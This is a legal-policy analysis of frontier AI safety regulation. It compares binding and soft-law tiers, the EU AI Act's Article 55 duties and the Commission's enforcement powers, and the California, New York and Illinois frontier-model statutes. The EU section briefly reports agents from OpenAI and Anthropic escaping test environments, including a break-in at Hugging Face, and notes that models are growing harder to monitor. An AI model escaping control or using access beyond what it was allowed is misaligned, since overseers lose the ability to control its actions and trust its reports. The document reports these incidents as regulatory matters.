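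The sample includes no hard law from Japan, but a Japanese expert said in an interview that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of the government screening telecommunications suppliers on security grounds through guidance that never named its target. In the United Arab Emirates, the Central Bank's 2026 guidance on AI is soft law, yet a licensed institution that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended transparency about AI. Industry resisted at first, according to another interviewee, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

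Some absolute bans may have little effect. Of the 39 in the sample, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Many of these are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

The evidence about practice is thin. It comes from interviews and expert comments, and nobody counted how many companies complied. The study was based on coded texts and could not show what regulators did with them. Schwab and colleagues still conclude that an instrument's tier reliably indicates its legal form but is an unreliable guide to the behaviour it produces.

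Some of these examples, though, show careless classification more than a fault in formal tiers. The Emirati central bank's power over licences presumably comes from legislation. If that power lets the bank count disregard for the guidance against a licensee, a binding rule attaches a consequence to the guidance, and the guidance is a recognised instrument. The same may be true of the sample's five financial-sector texts. All five are soft law, but Schwab and colleagues coded 15 of the texts' 21 provisions as enforceable because the issuing bodies hold enforcement powers. A developer would need to check whether those powers extend to a firm that merely ignores the guidance.

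Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI works through contracts, so only companies that want to sell to a ministry must meet its testing requirements. In the remaining examples, from telecommunications and Chile, the pressure seems to come from outside the law, perhaps because companies expect officials to remember who cooperated.

The method can handle such cases by recording enforcement practice in a field separate from the tier. This field would show whether any authority has acted on the provision, against whom and when, and how good the evidence is. An empty field means only that nobody has found such action, which is of little use to a developer when the law is only a few months old.

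Enforcement practice should be recorded separately from an obligation's tier, which reflects its formal status. A company that a ministry fines for ignoring guidance can argue in court that the ministry had no power to bind it, but a company charged under a neglected statute usually fails if it argues that nobody had enforced the statute before. Practice can also change with a new minister or a larger budget, while formal status changes only when a legislature, agency or court changes it. If one label covered both, a reader could not tell which had changed.

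Recording a body's formal powers does not replace the practice field either. Schwab and colleagues recorded whether each of 144 governing bodies had enforcement powers, and just under half did. Of the 31 bodies that governments had created or proposed specifically for AI, only four had such powers, and one of the four existed only in a Kenyan bill. These data do not show whether a body has the staff or money to use its powers.

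Once both fields are filled in, a developer can use the tier to determine what it must do, and the practice field to decide what to do first and which lawful refusals would have serious consequences. A binding rule that has never been enforced and a guideline that a ministry follows up on by phone may both need attention in the same week.

### Two invented clauses

A hypothetical country has an AI Safety Act in force that lets a ministry publish guidance but not make rules. Paragraph 12 of the ministry's guideline reads, "Developers must send the Ministry their dangerous-capability test results 14 days before releasing a frontier model." Section 20 of the Act reads, "The Safety Institute shall test every frontier model before release, and developers should give it access."

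The two clauses of Section 20 have to be classified separately because they address different parties. A quick reader might mistakenly conclude that both bind developers.

| | Guideline, paragraph 12 | Act, section 20: testing | Act, section 20: access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and power | Ministry, with power to publish guidance only | Legislature | Legislature |
| Wording | Commands | Commands | Recommends |
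| Addressee | Developer | Safety Institute, a state body | Developer |
| Breach and enforcer | No penalty and no enforcer | No consequence for the developer | No penalty and no enforcer |
| Linked binding rule | Section 9 of the Act | None that affects the developer | None |
| Tier | Recognised instrument | No tier: duty on the state | Persuasive guidance |
| Precision | 14 days before release | Before release, with no stated test | No stated form or date |
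| Enforcement practice | Ministry wrote to two late developers, and both then complied | Institute has tested one of six models | Two of six developers gave access |

Despite its "must", paragraph 12 is persuasive guidance, and a developer that ignores it does not break the law by that alone. The last question shows that the paragraph still has legal effect through section 9 of the Act, which requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm and tells the regulator to count timely delivery of test results as evidence that they have. If the regulator challenges a developer under section 9 and the developer has ignored paragraph 12, it will have to prove its reasonable steps in some other way. The ministry's letters suggest that officials would also contact the developer well before then.

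A developer that releases an untested model does not breach section 20. The Institute has failed in its own duty, possibly because the developer declined to give it access, which the developer was free to do.

Now suppose the finance ministry uses its rule-making power to adopt a regulation that forbids public bodies to buy any model the Institute has not tested. The wording of section 20 stays the same, but giving access now affects whether a developer can sell to the government. The recommendation to give it therefore becomes a recognised instrument from the day the regulation applies. A compliance team that watched only the country's AI legislation would miss this change, because it came through a rule on public purchasing.

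## The European Union: statute, code of practice and guidelines

The AI Act's main safety duty for the most capable models is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from developing the model. The Act defines systemic risks as those that come from the high capabilities of these models and can do serious harm across the Union, for example to public health or security. Article 55(1)(b) does not specify a test or an acceptable level of risk, so an engineering team relying on it alone would know very little about how to comply.

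Of the texts often called "the EU rules", only Article 55 binds a developer by itself. The Code of Practice, a Commission opinion and the Commission's guidelines supply the detail, as harmonised standards eventually will.

### The duty and the texts around it

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Article 55, so national regulators cannot bring their own cases under it.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the duty. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each model it then identifies the risks, studies them through evaluations and other evidence, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It sends the AI Office a report on the results. Every signatory has to consider four risks, none of which Article 55 mentions: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;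 loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

The Code also commits signatories to define who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment. Under the commitment, a signatory assigns four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory also describes the allocation in its framework and gives the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

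The Commission's report interprets the commitment by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute. Its summary describes providers as "required" to do these things, although only signatories have promised to. The report is persuasive guidance on how to read a recognised instrument, so it is two steps removed from Article 55.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion concluding that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Opinions have no binding force under the EU treaties, and this one calls for no action by developers, so it falls outside the five tiers. It still has a legal effect, because providers may rely only on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If the Commission reversed its assessment, signatories could no longer rely on the Code, even if its text stayed the same.

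The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 mostly explain who counts as a provider and which models the Act covers. They contain little about how to assess a risk, but they describe how the Commission plans to supervise companies that sign the Code and those that don't. The guidelines are persuasive, and a developer can challenge a decision based on them before the EU's Court of Justice.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a provider that meets one has a presumption of conformity once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 41 gives the same effect to "common specifications", which the Commission itself can adopt when no suitable standards exist. Providers do not have to follow either, so both are also recognised instruments, though with a stronger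 effect than the Code.

No harmonised standard on systemic risk appears to be in place yet. The standards for high-risk AI systems are also late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for those systems in July 2026.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Commentators disagree about whether following the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity or only a way to demonstrate compliance. The Act is easy to misread on this point because it deals with codes and standards in neighbouring sentences. Article 53(4) covers the duties of all general-purpose model providers, such as technical documentation and copyright policy, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for systemic risk. Under both, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The phrase "grants providers the presumption of conformity"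 appears only in the next sentence of each, which is about standards.

Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes these codes as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and cannot create a duty, but this one removes any serious doubt about what the articles already provide. A client therefore cannot rely on the Code for a presumption of conformity.

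The same regulation removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that the statute empowers the Commission to adopt, and give the code general validity within the Union. It was never clear what general validity would have meant for a company that had not signed the code. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publishes the result.

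Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. A lawyer could argue that no code can now qualify, so even signatories must prove compliance some other way. Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, which answers this argument. However, it cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, when the correct reference must be Article 55(2). A court would very probably disregard both drafting errors.

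Under Article 56(9), which the July amendments did not change, the Commission may also lay down common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider, including those that had not signed the code.

If something went wrong, a presumption of compliance would protect a provider more than a means of proof would. Suppose a provider follows every measure on cyberattacks in the Code, and someone later uses its model to break into hospital networks. If the provider had met a harmonised standard covering that duty, it would be presumed compliant until the Commission showed otherwise. With the Code, the provider can only offer its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

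The gap is smaller than it sounds in a case about fines, because the Commission must establish an infringement before it can fine anyone. It is larger during the preceding months of correspondence, when the provider is answering questions.

### What signatories, a partial signatory and Meta must prove

The published list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A signatory shows that it has assessed and mitigated systemic risk by pointing to its framework and model reports, and to evidence that it did what they describe. Signing alone proves little, and a signatory that never ran an evaluation cannot use the Code to show that it did.

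Signing the Code brings some advantages. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which makes its likely questions easier to predict. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. Breaking a code is not among the breaches for which that article allows fines.

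xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. For systemic risk, that put it in the same position as a full signatory. For transparency and copyright it was in the position of a company that had refused, and it had to show by other means that it met Article 53. "Did they sign?" is therefore too coarse a question, and a compliance record should name the chapter.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code's detail does go beyond the Act's, but Meta still owes the statutory duty and, under Article 55(2), must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

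The guidelines suggest that companies that have not signed the Code do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code and explaining the differences. They also warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

Signing the Code is optional, but people who say so usually leave out that a non-signatory still needs to justify its own methods. A board told only that the Code is optional may conclude that it has nothing more to consider. For example, a non-signatory may test its model for dangerous biological knowledge using only its own staff, but it needs a record showing why those tests were as informative as the ones the Code calls for. Without that record, it will have to prepare its justification after the Commission writes to it.

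### From dialogue to fines

Most supervision takes place without the use of formal powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers, set out in Articles 91 to 93 and 101, where dialogue is not enough.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | What the provider owes or can do |
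|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | No formal power needed | Ask about practices and comment on them | Cooperation, with no legal duty to reply |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance | A correct and complete answer by the deadline |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | Access to the model on the terms set in the decision |
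| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Compliance, or an offer of commitments that the Commission may make binding |
| Fine | Article 101 | Impose up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A right to answer the preliminary findings first |

Article 91, which governs requests for information about models, provides for only one kind of request, and the July 2026 amendments did not change it. The amendments did add a new Article 75a(3), which distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline, from requests by decision, which it must answer, but this applies only to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Some accounts include the distinction as an extra step for models too.

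Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to seek access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may ask for everything the provider's employees can access, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

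It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments require adequate resources for the office, but subject to the ordinary budget procedure, which rather weakens the requirement. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

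Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. If the provider offers suitable commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can issue a decision making them binding on that provider.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. The implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases it can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement (one based on first appearances) and can keep a model off the market.

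The power to issue emergency orders could provoke a lawsuit. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that call for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a company shut out of the market might argue that these provisions don't cover such a power. The argument is untested, and the regulation remains binding unless a court accepts it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page reproduces the rule that a provider that acted intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million, while one with €200 million risks up to €15 million, which is 7.5 percent of its turnover. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, a compliance firm's reproduction of the same text, shows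 that a provider can also be fined for refusing access to its model or ignoring a measure under Article 93, even if it has assessed its risks well.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It has five years to act, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

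### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers three weeks after it acquired them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while a legal note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm articles, gives 29 August. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, described the requests as having gone out that week, which rules out Saturday the 29th. Mätzler's firm also represents model providers and could follow the AI Office's supervision at first hand, so this report uses 24 August.

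Some of the questions concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Other letters went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, those companies had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogue. Their failure to take part seems to have led fairly directly to the formal letters.

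Arab48 applies the figure of more than 30 to safety measures, but the accounts closest to the requests apply it to copyright. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, says Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. It adds that several Chinese firms also received binding requests.

The companies were probably obliged to answer the letters, although the title, "Simple request for information", suggests otherwise. Under EU competition law and the new Article 75a(3), a company may decline a simple request, but it must not mislead the Commission if it replies. These letters, however, went to providers of models, whose duties to supply information come from Article 91. That article requires the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do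 so. Euractiv and Mondaq also describe an answer as legally required.

A company that did not reply would probably have received a second request before any fine, which is the sequence Euractiv describes. The unfortunate title might also help a company argue that it had not ignored the request negligently. Testing that argument would be expensive, and the companies that Virkkunen discussed in November had all replied.

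One of her remarks shows how easily the Code can be mistaken for law. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, she described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it does not require the testers to be external. The Code asks signatories to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

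The mistake is understandable, since nearly every large developer has signed the code, but it matters to Meta, which hasn't. A non-signatory asked about its external evaluators can correctly answer that the Act doesn't require any, but it then has to show that its own testing was good enough, which may be harder than hiring evaluators.

### The questions about escaped agents

On Friday 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. The date comes from Virkkunen's remarks to journalists in Lisbon, which ECO published the following Monday. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, places the approach in October. There may have been contact in both months, but Virkkunen's is the only dated account on the record.

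According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. If so, even a company that reports every incident it knows about will give the regulator an incomplete account.

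Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first test of enforcement. If the companies rely on the research and testing exemption in Article 2(8), the Commission can reply that Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the escapes show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

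The theory is somewhat persuasive for a model already on the market, because the provider of such a model must assess risks from every stage of its life. It is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Much may depend on which models were involved, which the Commission has also asked about.

The AI Office had not yet opened formal proceedings against the two companies in October, when news reports described it as "investigating" them. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any infringement decision or fine by then.

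If proceedings do open, timing will be a further difficulty. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk already applied to newly released models in July, but a company would surely object to a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission had the power to impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case against later failures, including any failure to correct risk assessments once the companies knew what had happened.

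## The United States: state statutes and the frameworks companies write

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety, so the binding duties written specifically for frontier developers in the United States come from California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, says the three statutes share a core template, and long passages of the California and New York texts are identical.

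The states require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and they can penalise a developer that breaks them. The EU instead imposes a broad duty through Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Commission judges whether a provider has met it.

### The shared core

The three statutes address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. In California and New York, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer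 or user.

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy) and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) mainly require developers to write documents and send or publish them. Neither statute bars a company from releasing a model on the ground that it is too dangerous.

The most important document is the frontier AI framework, which in California and New York must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary from the legislative database LegiScan, gives much the same list for Illinois.

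The transparency report, due when a company releases a model, is easier to write. Any frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In California and New York, a company can put all this in the system card it would probably publish anyway.

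Companies report critical safety incidents to a different office in each state. All three states require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but California lets a large developer choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while New York must agree to any departure from three months. New York's Act partly answers the earlier question about guidance on quarterly deadlines, because it sets the three-month interval itself and lets the responsible office adopt rules to implement it. A company that sends nothing for four months without an agreed schedule has therefore broken the Act, while one that misses a date found only in guidance has a better defence.

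The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblower protection, although such protection is often listed as part of the common template. Engineers in New York therefore have to rely on general employment law.

California's whistleblower protection is fairly strong. It covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on any investigation.

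Employees can enforce California's whistleblower rules in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* states that only attorneys general can enforce the three laws and that none creates a private right of action, which is accurate for California's safety duties but not for its whistleblower rules. The whistleblower rules also apply to smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's penalty clause does not cover.

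Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns and provides for confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state added stronger internal reporting duties to the template.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Similar subjects |
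| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Highest penalty under the main clause | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
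| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois entries on incident reports come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and those on penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

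### Who would notice a violation

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, through a civil action. SB 53 does not authorize anyone to inspect a model or demand a company's records, so the Attorney General would have to use that office's general investigative powers or wait for an employee to come forward. The Commission, by contrast, can obtain access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act.

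California also has no agency responsible for checking whether companies follow their frameworks, and incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. This helps explain why the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee wondered in August whether anyone was complying.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The report may suggest roughly how many incidents companies have reported, but it will not identify a company that broke its framework. Court filings are a better place to look for enforcement, since the state can recover a penalty only by suing.

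### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

Major developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, and the legislature's findings describe the practice as voluntary. A company that ignored its framework in 2024 broke a voluntary commitment.

SB 53 made these texts enforceable through two provisions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the first, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" make the framework binding on the company that wrote it. The second, section 22757.15, lets the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, for violations that include a company's failure to comply with its own framework.

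Those two provisions leave the company to decide most of what its framework will require. For example, the statute requires it to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set any. One developer might impose extra safeguards once a model gives a biology student useful help with a pathogen, while another might wait until a model can guide a novice through the whole process. Both would meet the requirement to describe a threshold, and each would have to follow the one it wrote.

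In the five-tier scheme, the framework is a recognised instrument, and the duty to comply with it is a binding rule. Two companies covered by the same statute can therefore have quite different obligations. Finding out what California requires of a particular developer means reading the framework on that developer's website as well as the statute.

They also have to pay attention to its verbs. A company that writes "We will test every model before release" plainly breaks that commitment if it releases an untested model. "We aim to test every model" is harder to enforce, because a company can have that aim and still leave some models untested. SB 53 does not specify how courts should treat such sentences.

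A company may redact parts of the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The duty to comply presumably covers the redacted passages, since they are part of the framework, but outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had followed them.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion, while the EU can impose fines of up to 3 percent. The total could grow because the limit applies to each violation, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a company skips the same test for four models, the Attorney General would probably count four violations. It is less clear whether a required monthly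 test that a company never ran counts as one violation or many.

### A promised evaluation that never happens

Suppose a large developer's published framework contains this sentence: "Before releasing a new frontier model, we will have an independent organisation test whether it can help people make biological weapons." The company plans to release a model on 1 June 2027, but the evaluator has no free staff until July. The company runs its own tests and releases the model on time.

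SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches the use of third parties, but it does not require outside evaluation. This company has violated SB 53 because it promised outside evaluation and didn't keep that promise. A competitor whose framework promises only internal tests could release an identical model without breaking the law.

The company risks a penalty of up to $1 million in California. If the model is also on sale in New York, the company risks another $1 million there for a first violation.

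The lapse is hard to hide because the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to fulfil its framework. An honest report discloses that nobody outside the company tested the model for this risk, and anyone can compare that with the framework. If the company instead claims that it followed the framework, it makes a materially false statement, which is a separate violation unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The state can also penalise a company for publishing a report that omits required content, so concealing the lapse by either route risks a further penalty.

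### Weakening the promise first

Now suppose the company's lawyers notice the problem on 10 May. SB 53 lets the company change its framework without state approval and sets no minimum that the new version must meet. The company must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the change is material, as dropping an outside evaluation surely is.

If the company adopts the change on 10 May, that period ends on 9 June, eight days after the release. The company would argue that it had to comply with the new version from 10 May, so the release was lawful even though the public had not yet seen the change. The Attorney General could reply that the statute requires compliance with a published framework, and that the old promise was still on the website on 1 June. Leaving the old promise on the website might also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages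 catastrophic risk.

The statute's wording supports either reading, but the company's reading gives the 30-day period some purpose. A cautious company would avoid the dispute by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. "Our evaluator was busy and we did not want to delay the release" would seem to be enough, even if it looks bad. But a false justification may itself be a materially misleading statement, for example if the company writes that outside tests add nothing to its own while internal emails show that it cared only about the release date.

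The old framework may also restrict how the company changes it. SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it. If the old framework requires a board vote before any material change, and managers make such a change without a vote, they violate the framework.

If a release on 1 June breached the framework, amending the framework on 2 June would not help, because nothing in SB 53 lets a new version excuse an earlier breach.

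### Disclosure statements and the Illinois audit

New York and Illinois go further than California by making the disclosure statement a condition of operating. New York also requires large developers to pay their share of the state's costs of administering the Act.

The statement covers the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, including those who held one in the previous five years. For a company with a publicly traded parent, the threshold is 50 percent. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

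The New York office has no stated power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe, although the filing requirement otherwise resembles a licence. After a hearing, the office can impose the $1,000 daily penalty without going to court. A full year without filing would cost $365,000. The Attorney General might also treat the missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, for which the main penalty clause allows up to $1 million.

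Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of whether developers comply with the Act. That description better fits METR's reading, under which the auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, than Morrison Foerster's. Morrison Foerster calls it a safety audit of frontier models, which suggests that auditors will test the models.

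On that reading, the auditor examines procedure. If the developer in the example skipped its outside evaluation in 2028, a competent auditor would look for the evaluator's report and find none. The same auditor could give the competitor a clean result, even if both models had gone through the same internal tests, because the competitor never promised an outside evaluation.

An auditor could likewise confirm that a company applied its threshold for biological risk correctly without considering whether the threshold was sensible. Passing an Illinois audit will therefore be poor evidence that a model is safe, though companies will be tempted to advertise it as evidence of safety.

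The audit should still be useful. Without it, a company's failure to follow its framework may be discovered only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong. With an annual audit, someone outside the company checks every year, and LegiScan's summary mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The state's decision to delay the audits is also sensible, since few firms do this work. MultiState estimates that the delay gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

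### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add in California

California has no such audit requirement. In September 2026 it adopted two statutes about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 concerns auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". To be designated, an organisation must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and manage its own conflicts of interest. A developer may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the final text, still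 describes a state AI safety commission from an earlier version of the bill.

AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors must meet independence standards, which include not negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements.

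Anyone who sells these audits will therefore have to register, while designation is an optional mark of expertise. Neither registration nor designation certifies an AI model, and SB 813 requires the agency to post a notice that its criteria do not amount to a state endorsement of any model.

Verification has a limited effect in court. If someone sues a developer for harm that a model caused, SB 813 makes an audit done to a standard identified under the statute "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can put the audit before the jury, which decides how much weight to give it. An audit report would often have been admissible anyway, so the provision mainly prevents arguments over its relevance.

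The developer would have gained much more under the first version of the bill. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models. In suits over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The two versions differ in a similar way to a harmonised standard and the Code of Practice in the EU.

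The provision also covers only claims about harm. If the Attorney General sues a developer for breaking its framework, the issue is whether the developer followed the framework, and SB 813 gives the audit no special status in that case. The provision also can't help anyone until the state has identified a standard that an audit could follow.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that the scheme was premature because California had no general requirement that private companies audit their AI. That is a fair point about timing, but Illinois's audit requirement begins the same day California's criteria are due, and some developers will be looking for auditors by then.

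### Detailed knowledge or vague promises

There is a good case for making companies write their own rules. Developers know what their models can do, which tests are informative and which safeguards slow an attacker down. A legislature would need months to write a testing rule, and the next generation of models might make it useless. A company can revise its framework in a week and must review it at least once a year under SB 53. The legislature's findings refer to using industry expertise and recognising leading safety practices. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters see the statute as a critical first step on transparency.

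The design also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to an outside evaluation can be fined for skipping it, while one that commits only to "consider external input where appropriate" takes almost no legal risk. Competent lawyers reviewing a draft framework will notice this and change "will" to "may". The law then puts more legal risk on the more careful company, when a safety law should do the opposite.

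New York's requirement to describe the subjects "in detail" offers some protection against vague frameworks, because a page of generalities may not comply, and the state can penalise a company for publishing a non-compliant framework. But a company can describe a weak procedure in detail. The EU's Code of Practice may do more to keep frameworks specific. Its signatories must also write a framework for the EU, and a company that uses the same document for the EU and California makes its European commitments enforceable in California.

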